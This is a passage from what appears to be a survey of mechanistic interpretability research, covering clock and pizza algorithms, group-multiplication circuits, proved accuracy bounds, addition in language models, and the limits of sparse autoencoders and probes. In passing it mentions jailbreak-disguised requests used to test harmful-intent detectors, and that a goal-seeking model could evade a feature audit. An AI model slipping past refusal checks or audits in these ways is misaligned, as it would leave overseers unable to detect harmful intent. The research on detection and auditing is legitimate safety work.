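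Several of the same researchers then challenged the clock interpretation directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, before the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. The inputs formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the pizza do, rather than the empty circle that the clock should have produced.

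The formula for a neuron helps explain this. If its shifts φ and ψ are equal, the neuron's value depends only on the sum of the two points, which gives a disc. If they vary independently, the values for all pairs form the surface of a doughnut. The shifts were nearly equal across hundreds of networks, with both constant and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock could exist in theory but does not arise naturally.

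The evidence falls a little short of showing that one of the field's best-known successes credited a network with an algorithm it did not run. The disc describes what reaches the first layer of neurons, not everything that happens afterwards. The study's appendix also reports a "very strong difference" between the two kinds of network on the older measure of how similarly a network treats its two inputs, although the two kinds overlap too much for the measure to classify every network. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also combined the simple sum of waves with a wave in a + b, as the clock requires. So ordinary attention probably contributes something beyond averaging, but less than a pure clock would need.

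Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for common structure without first guessing an algorithm. The method finds a small set of directions in a network's activations that the task depends on, then fits a rule for how activations move within the space they span. In three transformers trained to add modulo 53, the rule for adding 1 to an input was a set of rotations, though the rotation speeds differed between networks. With further training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the sets grew from about 15 to 50 directions as the networks added redundant rotations. Listing a network's parts would therefore have made it look quite different at two stages of training, even though it was still adding by rotation.

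The same method found one direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. This is good evidence that circuits that look different can run the same algorithm. But Schiffman's rotations don't settle the dispute over the clock, because a network might produce them by multiplying coordinates or by averaging points.

### Two accounts of shuffling

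Modular addition is a group operation. Another is combining two successive shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a network that learns this operation has 14,400 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of shuffles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix using a representation. In a representation, multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network would multiply the matrices for a and b, then score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for doing ab and then undoing c. When c is correct, undoing it returns every card to its place, and the trace is as large as possible. With rotation matrices, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock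 is a special case.

The outputs of their main network fitted this well. Scores calculated from only two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the 120 outputs, and using those scores alone reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues also reported finding the matrices inside the network, including the product.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same architecture and task but found no matrix multiplication, apart from a simple rule for whether a shuffle is odd or even. According to the paper, most neurons track sets of shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

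Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 exactly when k and m are the same. A neuron can check this by giving each place a number:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If places k and m are both 2, the values are −2 and 2, which add to zero. If k is 2 and m is 4, the total is −4, which ReLU also turns into zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed gives 4 in this case, so the two outputs distinguish a match from a mismatch. Other neurons do the same for other starting and finishing places.

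The two accounts can lead to the same output scores. In the simplest matrices for shuffles, the trace is the number of cards left in place, which is five for the correct answer and three for an answer that swaps two cards by mistake. A network that tracks individual cards and counts how many end up in the right place gives the same scores. A close match between outputs and traces is therefore poor evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

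Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening in 128 networks. Reversing the signs of the values from one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both sets had no effect. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which preserves information that ReLU discards, left accuracy at 100 per cent and made the loss several million times smaller. The matrix account does not predict that improvement.

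Even so, the coset account was incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each earlier team had identified a real property of single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. For one representation of the five-card shuffles, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that follows one of these vectors varies with a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on each coset.

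The new account also explained a puzzling earlier result, that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs a set of at least 5 vectors and the second at least 10. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked the way the coset account describes, and got results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the account, passing them was weak evidence for it.

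For both tasks, researchers revised the algorithms more than the observations behind them. The circles, representations and cosets all appear in the later accounts. Most of the revisions were to the explanation of how the network combines these parts, which is what an algorithm has to specify. Two tasks are too few to estimate how often published algorithms fail, especially since researchers return to the cases they disagree about. But researchers had better conditions for finding the right algorithm in these two tasks than in any study of a language model.

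### What a proved bound guarantees

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would reward an account for explaining how the whole network gets its answers. They converted each account into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy:

1. Use the account to build an ideal version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the ideal network's score for the correct answer is ahead of every other score.
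3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose that, for one pair of inputs, the correct answer leads by 3 in the ideal network, and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 2. The real network must then be right on that pair. If the differences could reduce the lead by 4, the real network might still be right, but the program can't count the pair. If the program counts 95 per cent of all pairs, the real network must be right on at least 95 per cent.

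This guarantee holds even if the account is wrong. However, a bad account gives an ideal network unlike the real one, so the differences outweigh the lead and the guaranteed minimum falls. Running the network on every input would also give a perfect guarantee, without any understanding of the network. The guarantee is therefore evidence for the account only if the program is also faster than checking every input, because it can save time only by using structure the account describes.

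Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds, while their program took 0.75. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, because the program could guarantee nothing for about half the networks. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many departed from the new account. Among the 55 networks with no such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

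All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts described, so a researcher who looked only for those properties would have claimed to understand every network. Yet the program built from the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. The account could still be true, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that theirs may have been too pessimistic.

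A high guarantee is much stronger evidence than a good match with a sample of outputs, because it rules out any error larger than the guarantee allows on the inputs it covers. It does not rule out other accounts that would also work, and it does not apply to inputs outside the task. The guarantee here covers 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The method also needs a precise definition of the right answer, which is available for shuffling cards but not for most of what people ask language models to do.

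### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add as a small part of learning to predict text, so they may not use the same circuits as a network trained only on addition. Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how language models add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a "bag of heuristics", a set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an input in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. No single neuron computes the sum, but together they raise the probability of the right answer the most.

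In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that language models add using a version of the clock algorithm. They found that models represent a number on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line that tracks its size, which together form a generalised helix. In their account, the model combines the helices of the two inputs into the helix of their sum.

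The third account comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the traced circuit has two parallel pathways. One estimates the approximate size of the answer. The other finds that the answer ends in 5, using features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method.

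| Account | Models | Inputs | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Short problems in all four operations | Remove the neurons whose patterns match the problem |
| Trigonometry | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Replace activations with points on a fitted helix |
| Parallel pathways | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Suppress or swap features on a pathway |

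The accounts conflict less than their names suggest, because the circles could supply the same information as Anthropic's two pathways. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. If the model got that angle wrong by as much as 10 degrees, it would still place the answer between 92 and 98, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

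One neuron could also fit both accounts. Suppose its input is a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5. After ReLU, the neuron might be active only for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. Researchers could describe it as a heuristic about the last digit or as part of a circular representation of the sum. The heuristic and trigonometric studies both examined Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, so differences between models can't explain their different descriptions.

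The accounts disagree mainly about how the model gets from the two inputs to their sum. A table needs an entry for each combination of digits, whereas a rotation applies one rule to all of them. Anthropic's table features come from a transcoder, so they may be fragments of a single rotation. Conversely, a smooth curve like the helix can summarise the combined output of many unrelated neurons. None of the three accounts includes a separate step for the schoolbook carry, which is consistent with the doubts about an alignment map's finding of a carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the models turn the two helices into the helix of the sum, which is the step where the clock and pizza algorithms differ.

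## Whether explanations hold on inputs they were not tested on

A network that adds modulo 59 can receive only 3,481 different inputs, and a researcher who mistakes the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm will still predict every answer correctly. Language models regularly receive new kinds of input, so critics warn that a wrong account of a model's algorithm may lead to wrong predictions. Several groups have studied how often this happens by building an explanation from one kind of input and checking it on another.

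### Matching brackets

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to complete sequences of brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so after "( [ { < >" the next closing bracket must be "}". The sequences used 20 types of bracket. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and it never exceeded ten in training.

Other researchers had already worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer could do this task. The first layer subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, which gives the depth. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket with the current depth. In the example, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, so the second layer picks "{", where the depth was also 3.

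The trained models also had two layers and seemed to work in a similar way. An attention layer computes how much weight to give each position by comparing vectors called keys and queries. In plots, the second layer's keys and queries were sorted by depth. These plots show only a few of the vectors' 32 dimensions, but researchers often infer algorithms from plots like them. Friedman and colleagues therefore ran simplified versions of the model. In one version, they kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training sequences. In another, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. A third version kept the original vectors but made attention all-or-nothing, so the second layer attended only to the bracket with the highest score.

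They compared these versions with the original on three kinds of sequence. The first kind had a pattern of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training, but with different bracket types. The second had new patterns, and the third had deeper nesting than any training sequence.

| Sequences | Original model's accuracy | Four dimensions | All-or-nothing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement with the original | Close match |
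| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Much less agreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Much less agreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A researcher who checked only familiar patterns would conclude that four dimensions are enough to explain the model, and would then expect the model to fail on many new patterns that it handles almost perfectly. The clustered version had the same weakness.

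### Errors in both directions

The simplified vectors kept only a rough version of the depth. One of the most prominent features the keys and queries encode is whether the depth is odd or even. In the example, the depth was 1 at "(" and 3 at "{", so a second layer that matched only on odd or even depth might attend to "(" instead of "{" and predict ")". The simplified models did make this kind of mistake. When they attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one.

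Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can account for little of the variation in the training data and still be essential on harder inputs. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will drop such a feature. Sparse autoencoders can miss rare features for a similar reason.

All-or-nothing attention errs in the other direction. The original model spreads its attention over several brackets, and on deep sequences it can give the correct bracket the largest share and still answer wrongly. Suppose it gives 40 per cent to the correct "{" and 30 per cent to each of two "(" brackets. If the rest of the model added up these shares, "(" would win by 60 to 40. All-or-nothing attention ignores the two smaller shares and gets the answer right. It is closer to the handwritten algorithm than the model is, so an explanation based on it credits the model with a cleaner algorithm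 than the one it runs.

The second kind of error is more dangerous if people rely on the explanation, because they will expect the model to handle inputs on which it fails. It also shows that an explanation can get more answers right than the model does and be a worse explanation as a result.

Computing the simplified vectors from more varied data would probably help in some cases. But the researcher would have to know which kinds of data to add, and the simplification might still drop important features because they are too weak. Friedman and colleagues point out that neuroscientists had the same problem when studying the retina. Early experiments used simple bars and grids, which could not have shown that some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

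### Completing computer code

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of a computer program. The four-layer models were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. This time the researchers simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the characters it had originally got right.

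Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen. The difference was larger for closing brackets and names repeated from earlier in the program than for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the few characters before them. One head seemed to find earlier occurrences of a name and copy what came next. Simplifying it to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in another language.

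Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another experiment, where the task was to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the gap between the model and its simplification was small for longer sequences and absent for new combinations with the verb "jump". Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always expose a bad simplification, but they do when the model relies on precise information that the simplification removed.

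All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. A full explanation of a language model simplifies many parts at once, which could make the errors larger, but we can't tell from these experiments how much larger.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A model can do perfectly on familiar data by following any of several rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals reveal which rule it will follow on new data in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 transformers to accept or reject sequences made from one type of bracket. A counting rule accepts a sequence if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires each bracket to open before it closes. The training data contained only sequences that satisfied both rules or neither, like the first three in this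 table.

| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| ))() | Reject | Reject | Reject |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| )(() | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 sequences like the last two, where counting and nesting disagree. All the models had reached at least 99 per cent on familiar data, but some now accepted every new sequence, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them. Another 18 models followed the rule in the last column, accepting a sequence if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on familiar data, where it gets half the invalid sequences wrong.

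All 18 models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. The researchers suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training and the finished models suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, it resembles the carry component that is inactive on every sum without a carry, and the models' answers to familiar inputs would not reveal it.

To predict from a model's internals which rule it would follow, the researchers looked at attention from the end of each familiar sequence. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point, as at the third bracket of "())(". Some attention heads separated violations from all other positions by attending more to one group than to the other. The researchers expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with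 such a head rejected most of the new sequences. Of the models that rejected most of the new sequences, 68 per cent had such a head.

"Most" is a loose standard, since only 28 of the 270 models rejected at least 90 per cent of the new sequences. The prediction therefore describes a model's general tendency, not its answer to a given sequence.

A stricter test used models that had played no part in fitting the predictor. The scores below are AUROCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

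| What the prediction used | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a researcher has already seen models trained with the same settings, the settings alone predict behaviour better than either set of internals alone. The internals still add some information, because where models with the same depth and weight decay behaved differently, those with a violation-tracking head tended to follow the nesting rule more closely. For models trained with new settings, the settings predict hardly better than guessing, and the internals predict better. But general statistics such as the largest attention weight, which don't depend on the concept of nesting, did at least as well as the violation-tracking heads.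 The experiment is good evidence that attention on familiar data contains information about behaviour on new data, but it doesn't show that the human-readable description of a head made the prediction work.

A second task was to turn English statements into questions by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that always moves the first auxiliary would begin with "Doesn't". In the training data, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules fitted it. Of 79 models, 59 had an early attention head that attended to the main auxiliary. About 76 per cent of those used the correct rule on new sentences, and 85 per cent of the models that used it had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67 per cent) used the correct rule, so checking for the head predicts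 which rule a model uses only moderately better than guessing "correct" every time.

### Prediction without a causal role

Li and colleagues also tested whether the violation-tracking heads cause the behaviour they predict. They made every head in a model attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the attention pattern but leaves the rest of the model in place. Some heads always attend to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Other heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Models with these heads followed the rule more after the change, so the heads had been reducing compliance with the rule even though their presence predicts it.

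The researchers compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. A doctor can use hair color to predict a patient's reaction, but dyeing the hair won't change it. Similarly, the heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or they may help on familiar sequences and malfunction on new ones. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

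An analysis can therefore predict behaviour without being faithful. Such an analysis may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a model will behave badly in a new setting, but it would mislead an engineer who removed the second type of head to weaken the nesting rule. Discovering that the head and the rule go together also requires many trained models whose behaviour on the new data is already known, and no laboratory will train 270 copies of its largest model for this purpose. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single point in its training.

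Li and colleagues leave open that causes can be useful for prediction. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than features without one. They present the heads that suppress their own rule as proof that such heads can exist, not as a general result.

Their results do weaken one common check, in which a researcher removes a component, sees no damage on the tested inputs and concludes that the model doesn't need it. That conclusion may be wrong for other inputs. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6 per cent on average but substantially changed accuracy on new ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24.

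### Sparse autoencoders under changed data

SAEs let researchers test a prediction they had made in advance. If latents match a model's own concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should not learn accidental patterns in its training data and should keep working when the data changes. An ordinary linear probe can use every entry of the activation, so it has more opportunity to learn those patterns.

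Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built from SAE latents with simple logistic regression on the activations. They used 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks, they also tested the classifiers on changed data. They translated some prompts into another language, altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two standard tasks. Logistic regression generally did better on the changed data.

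One explanation that failed on new inputs was a language model's description of a latent as "mentions of living rooms". The latent detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but in French prompts its AUROC fell to 0.64. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The label fitted every input used to write or check it, but the latent responded mainly to the English words rather than to the concept the label described.

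The researchers first suspected that accidental correlations caused the drop in score. They asked another language model to rank latents by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. On the living-room task, this raised the score on changed data by only 0.024, far less than the drop. Most of the drop came from relevant latents that stopped working.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a task closer to safety work: detecting whether a user wants the model to help with something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as asking how many words it has. On a final test with different datasets and different jailbreaks, a linear probe still scored above 0.999. A single latent could not fit the training data well. Classifiers with about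 20 latents fit it and worked on similar prompts, but they transferred worse than the linear probe. The team had expected them to transfer better.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored lower than probes on the original activations, by 0.0018 on prompts like those in training and by 0.048 on the changed ones, a drop about 27 times as large. Training the SAE further on conversations only reduced the larger drop to 0.039. This is the most direct evidence that the information a sparse dictionary discards can matter more outside the tested distribution than inside it.

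Smith and colleagues do not commit to one explanation for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. The SAE may also lack the right latents, or represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. They had used readable latents to find that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions, and removing this clue helped the linear probe as well as the SAE method. They nevertheless decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

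Linear probes do not always transfer well either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked at whether a model represents a question as answerable. The best sparse autoencoder latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on the original data, compared with 0.9 for linear probes, but results on other datasets varied widely. A few latents matched the linear probe on one dataset, and both methods did badly on another.

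A successful linear probe also doesn't explain the model's algorithm. It shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not how the model computes or uses that information. The comparison is still relevant to explanations because it shows how much information about a concept people lose when they describe it with a few nameable latents.

### Responses to the negative results

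Peng, Movva and colleagues (*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, 2025) replied that the negative results concern concepts people had chosen beforehand. When the concept is already known, as with a classifier for harmful intent, a supervised method will usually detect it better than an SAE, because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, as when researchers ask what makes readers click on a headline or what a model represents when it adds numbers.

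This distinction fits the evidence well, including the DeepMind team's discovery of the question marks. But an explanation discovered this way is still a hypothesis, and it needs the same tests on new inputs as any other. A researcher who discovers a "living room" latent without looking for one still has to find out whether it responds to living rooms or to the two English words.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the technical cause by studying new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, while the test data contains 1 and 3 together. SAEs recovered the active concepts poorly on such combinations, much as the dictionary of coloured shapes failed on a red circle.

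An SAE could fail here because its encoder estimates the latents in a single pass, or because its dictionary is wrong. To find out which, the researchers replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents for each activation. This search recovered the concepts almost perfectly on new combinations when it used the true dictionary, so the task was possible. It did worse with the SAE's dictionary because many of the directions were wrong. Older methods of learning a dictionary did better than SAEs on small problems but also failed when there were many concepts.

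Some results on real models are more encouraging. On Gemma-2-2B, a method that uses a learned dictionary and runs a new search for each activation beat a standard type of SAE on all eight datasets tested. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to beat a probe on the raw activations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also explain how a linear probe can work perfectly on familiar data and fail on new combinations. In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. The product of the activation with the first feature's direction is positive if that feature is on alone and negative if either of the others is on alone, so a probe that checks the sign is always right in these cases. But if the first feature is on at strength 0.4 and the second at strength 1, the product is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the probe misses the first feature.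 The first feature can still be recovered, because only one mixture of two features gives this activation, but doing so takes a nonlinear method.

The same difficulty grows with scale. Suppose a model represents a million concepts, with 100 active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 100 × ln(1,000,000/100), or 920, dimensions to recover them. A linear method needs about 20,000, but transformers often have only around 4,000 dimensions. These are rough theoretical figures, but they help explain why a direction can work on the data where researchers found it and fail elsewhere.

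### Changing the format of a prompt

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found such a failure after a very small change. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it operated live websites. At each step, the model received a list of possible actions, and in about a third of cases it chose one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box the page didn't have. A linear probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Pushing the activation along a probe's direction at a slightly later point corrected 85 per cent of the errors and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid actions.

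By the usual standards, the researchers had found a direction for invented actions and confirmed it by intervention. When they then presented the list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, the probes became much less accurate and the intervention lost much of its effect, even though the probes had been trained on the same examples in JSON. The direction must have depended partly on the list's format.

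Circuits have shown related problems. As described earlier, circuits found on one variant of a task sometimes reproduce a model's behaviour poorly on another. Individual parts can also change roles. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, 77 per cent of the violation-tracking heads still tracked violations on new sequences, but a quarter of the second type of head, which should have attended to the other positions, consistently attended to violations instead. A circuit diagram drawn from familiar sequences would have given these heads the wrong role on the new ones.

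The website study also shows why it can be hard to run a clean test. Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the action list at steps where it had chosen correctly. This changed the model's choice when the list was the only source of the answer. In about half of the valid steps, however, the model had already used the same page element and could recover the answer from its own history. Someone who studied only one of these groups of steps would correctly describe one way the model gets the answer but miss the other, which is a scope error.

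The most successful intervention on sets of attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. Researchers would normally compare two prompts that differ in one respect. Here, removing the action the model had chosen led it to invent an action in only 38 per cent of cases. After a single step, the two runs had also reached different pages and were no longer comparable.

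The evidence on transfer between models is more encouraging. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits across training and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent even when the components differed. A description of the high-level mechanism may also hold across prompts better than a list of attention heads would, but the study did not vary the prompts.

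### Designing a test on new inputs

A useful test needs inputs on which the rival algorithms disagree. The sequence "())(" distinguishes an algorithm that counts brackets from one that checks nesting, but a million more sequences like those used in training would not. Changing the inputs at random is much less efficient, because a simplification can stay accurate under many changes that don't involve what it left out, as happened with the code models on deeper nesting.

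Researchers should also write down their predictions before they run the model. A vague account such as "the model represents depth" can fit almost any result afterwards. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise prediction of where the model would place depths above ten, because they had not worked out how the lower layers compute them. Results on those inputs therefore could not refute their bracket-counting explanation. Gurnee and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, give a better example. They inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it would fail, and built a "visual illusion" to test the prediction.

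An explanation has to predict what the model will do, which may differ from the right answer. A test scored by correctness would have rated all-or-nothing attention above the model it was supposed to explain. A model's individual answers are also more informative than its overall score. The 18 models that followed the first-bracket rule rejected about 55 per cent of the new sequences, and that rate looks like an unreliable version of nesting. Only the pattern of their answers showed that they were consistently following a third rule, which nobody had proposed.

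Tests should also use inputs on which the model still behaves systematically. If it answers at random, every account of its algorithm will fail, including the correct one. Friedman and colleagues chose new inputs that they expected the models to handle at least partly.

A successful prediction should then beat simple alternatives. Li and colleagues' comparison with training settings was valuable because it showed that depth, width and weight decay alone predicted a model's rule better than its attention heads did when the settings were familiar. For a language model, the alternative might be a person's guess about what it will do next, based only on its outputs.

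These requirements are easiest to meet when the rival rules are known, as they are for brackets. For a language model's refusals, researchers would first have to think of the possible rules. For example, the model might refuse requests that show harmful intent, use certain phrasings or resemble the safety tests. Researchers could then write requests for which these rules predict different responses. If the results lead them to revise the explanation, those requests become part of the tested distribution, and the researchers need new requests to test the revised explanation.

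## Whether human concepts can describe what a model computes

Researchers can only test rules that somebody has thought of. They could state the first-bracket rule in a sentence once they noticed it, but a language model might use rules that don't fit in a sentence, or that depend on concepts people don't have. In that case, better test inputs would show that an explanation was wrong but wouldn't help anyone find the right one.

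Sceptics give several reasons to doubt that human concepts can describe what a model computes. Some concern the limits of the concepts, and others concern how researchers look for them in models.

### Loop counters and chess moves

The 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis came from a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who worked on SAEs. Its author accepts that networks represent many variables as directions, but objects to the stronger claim that the whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning people can understand in isolation. Few researchers would defend this claim explicitly, but some plans depend on it, such as "enumerative safety", which involves listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous.

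The essay's simplest counterexample is the counter in a program that repeats a step a fixed number of times. A latent that means "two repetitions left" might be active partway through a multiplication, a puzzle about rotating a shape and a request to count along the alphabet. A labeller who compared these texts would probably find nothing in common. The latent isn't tied to a particular output either, so only someone who already understands the program could tell what it means.

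However, "two repetitions left" is an ordinary human idea. The example counts against labelling latents one at a time from the texts that activate them, but it doesn't show that human concepts can't describe the computation.

The essay also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit representation*. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it encodes the rule, as a spreadsheet cell encodes a formula. It represents the rule tacitly if its behavior fits the rule but no part encodes it. Dennett thinks that some representation must be tacit. If a chess player chooses a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board, the player still has to work out which moves are legal in the picture. Consulting a second picture would raise the same problem, so at some point the player must simply respond in the right way. Similarly, a network might move its knights correctly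 because of many small circuits, without any feature for how knights move.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through future positions. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because A led to better positions in a search 200 moves deep. The network may contain a readable estimate of who is winning, but no variable holds the reason for preferring A, so a complete list of the network's features would not include it. The essay's author uses AlphaZero only to show that tacit computation is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model.

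Tacit representation makes it hard to prove that a model lacks something. Animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though most have no internal representation of that goal. An auditor who searched a model for a "goal" feature could likewise find nothing and wrongly conclude that it pursues no goal. But human concepts can still describe an algorithm that a catalogue of features leaves out. For example, "it searched ahead and A came out better" is a good explanation of AlphaZero's move, and anyone can understand it.

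### A model that draws giraffes

In a thought experiment from an online debate about SAEs, a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to draw the shapes. When the model draws a giraffe, it has no variable for "giraffe".

An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant" anyway, because each animal is a recurring pattern in the activations. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". Researchers might then believe that the model had packed hundreds of animals into a small space and drew each one from its own entry. But if someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the model would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. The researchers' account could not explain this, because a catalogue of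 known animals has no entry for a unicorn.

The SAE fails here in the same way as with the blue square, which causes an extrapolation error. But furriness and size are also human concepts. The researchers would have chosen the wrong human concepts, even though every label accurately described the inputs.

Another participant in the debate replied that language models differ from the animal model because they do many kinds of task but only about one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with fifty variables each. A dictionary of 50,000 latents could represent every variable, but representing 1,000 specific combinations for each task, like the individual animals, would take a million. The limited dictionary size therefore pushes the SAE towards the model's own variables, while the sparsity penalty pushes it towards combinations such as "fat giraffe".

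A larger dictionary eases the space limit, as with the coloured shapes. Bhalla and colleagues found partly redundant latents, which fall between the two outcomes.

### New words for machine concepts

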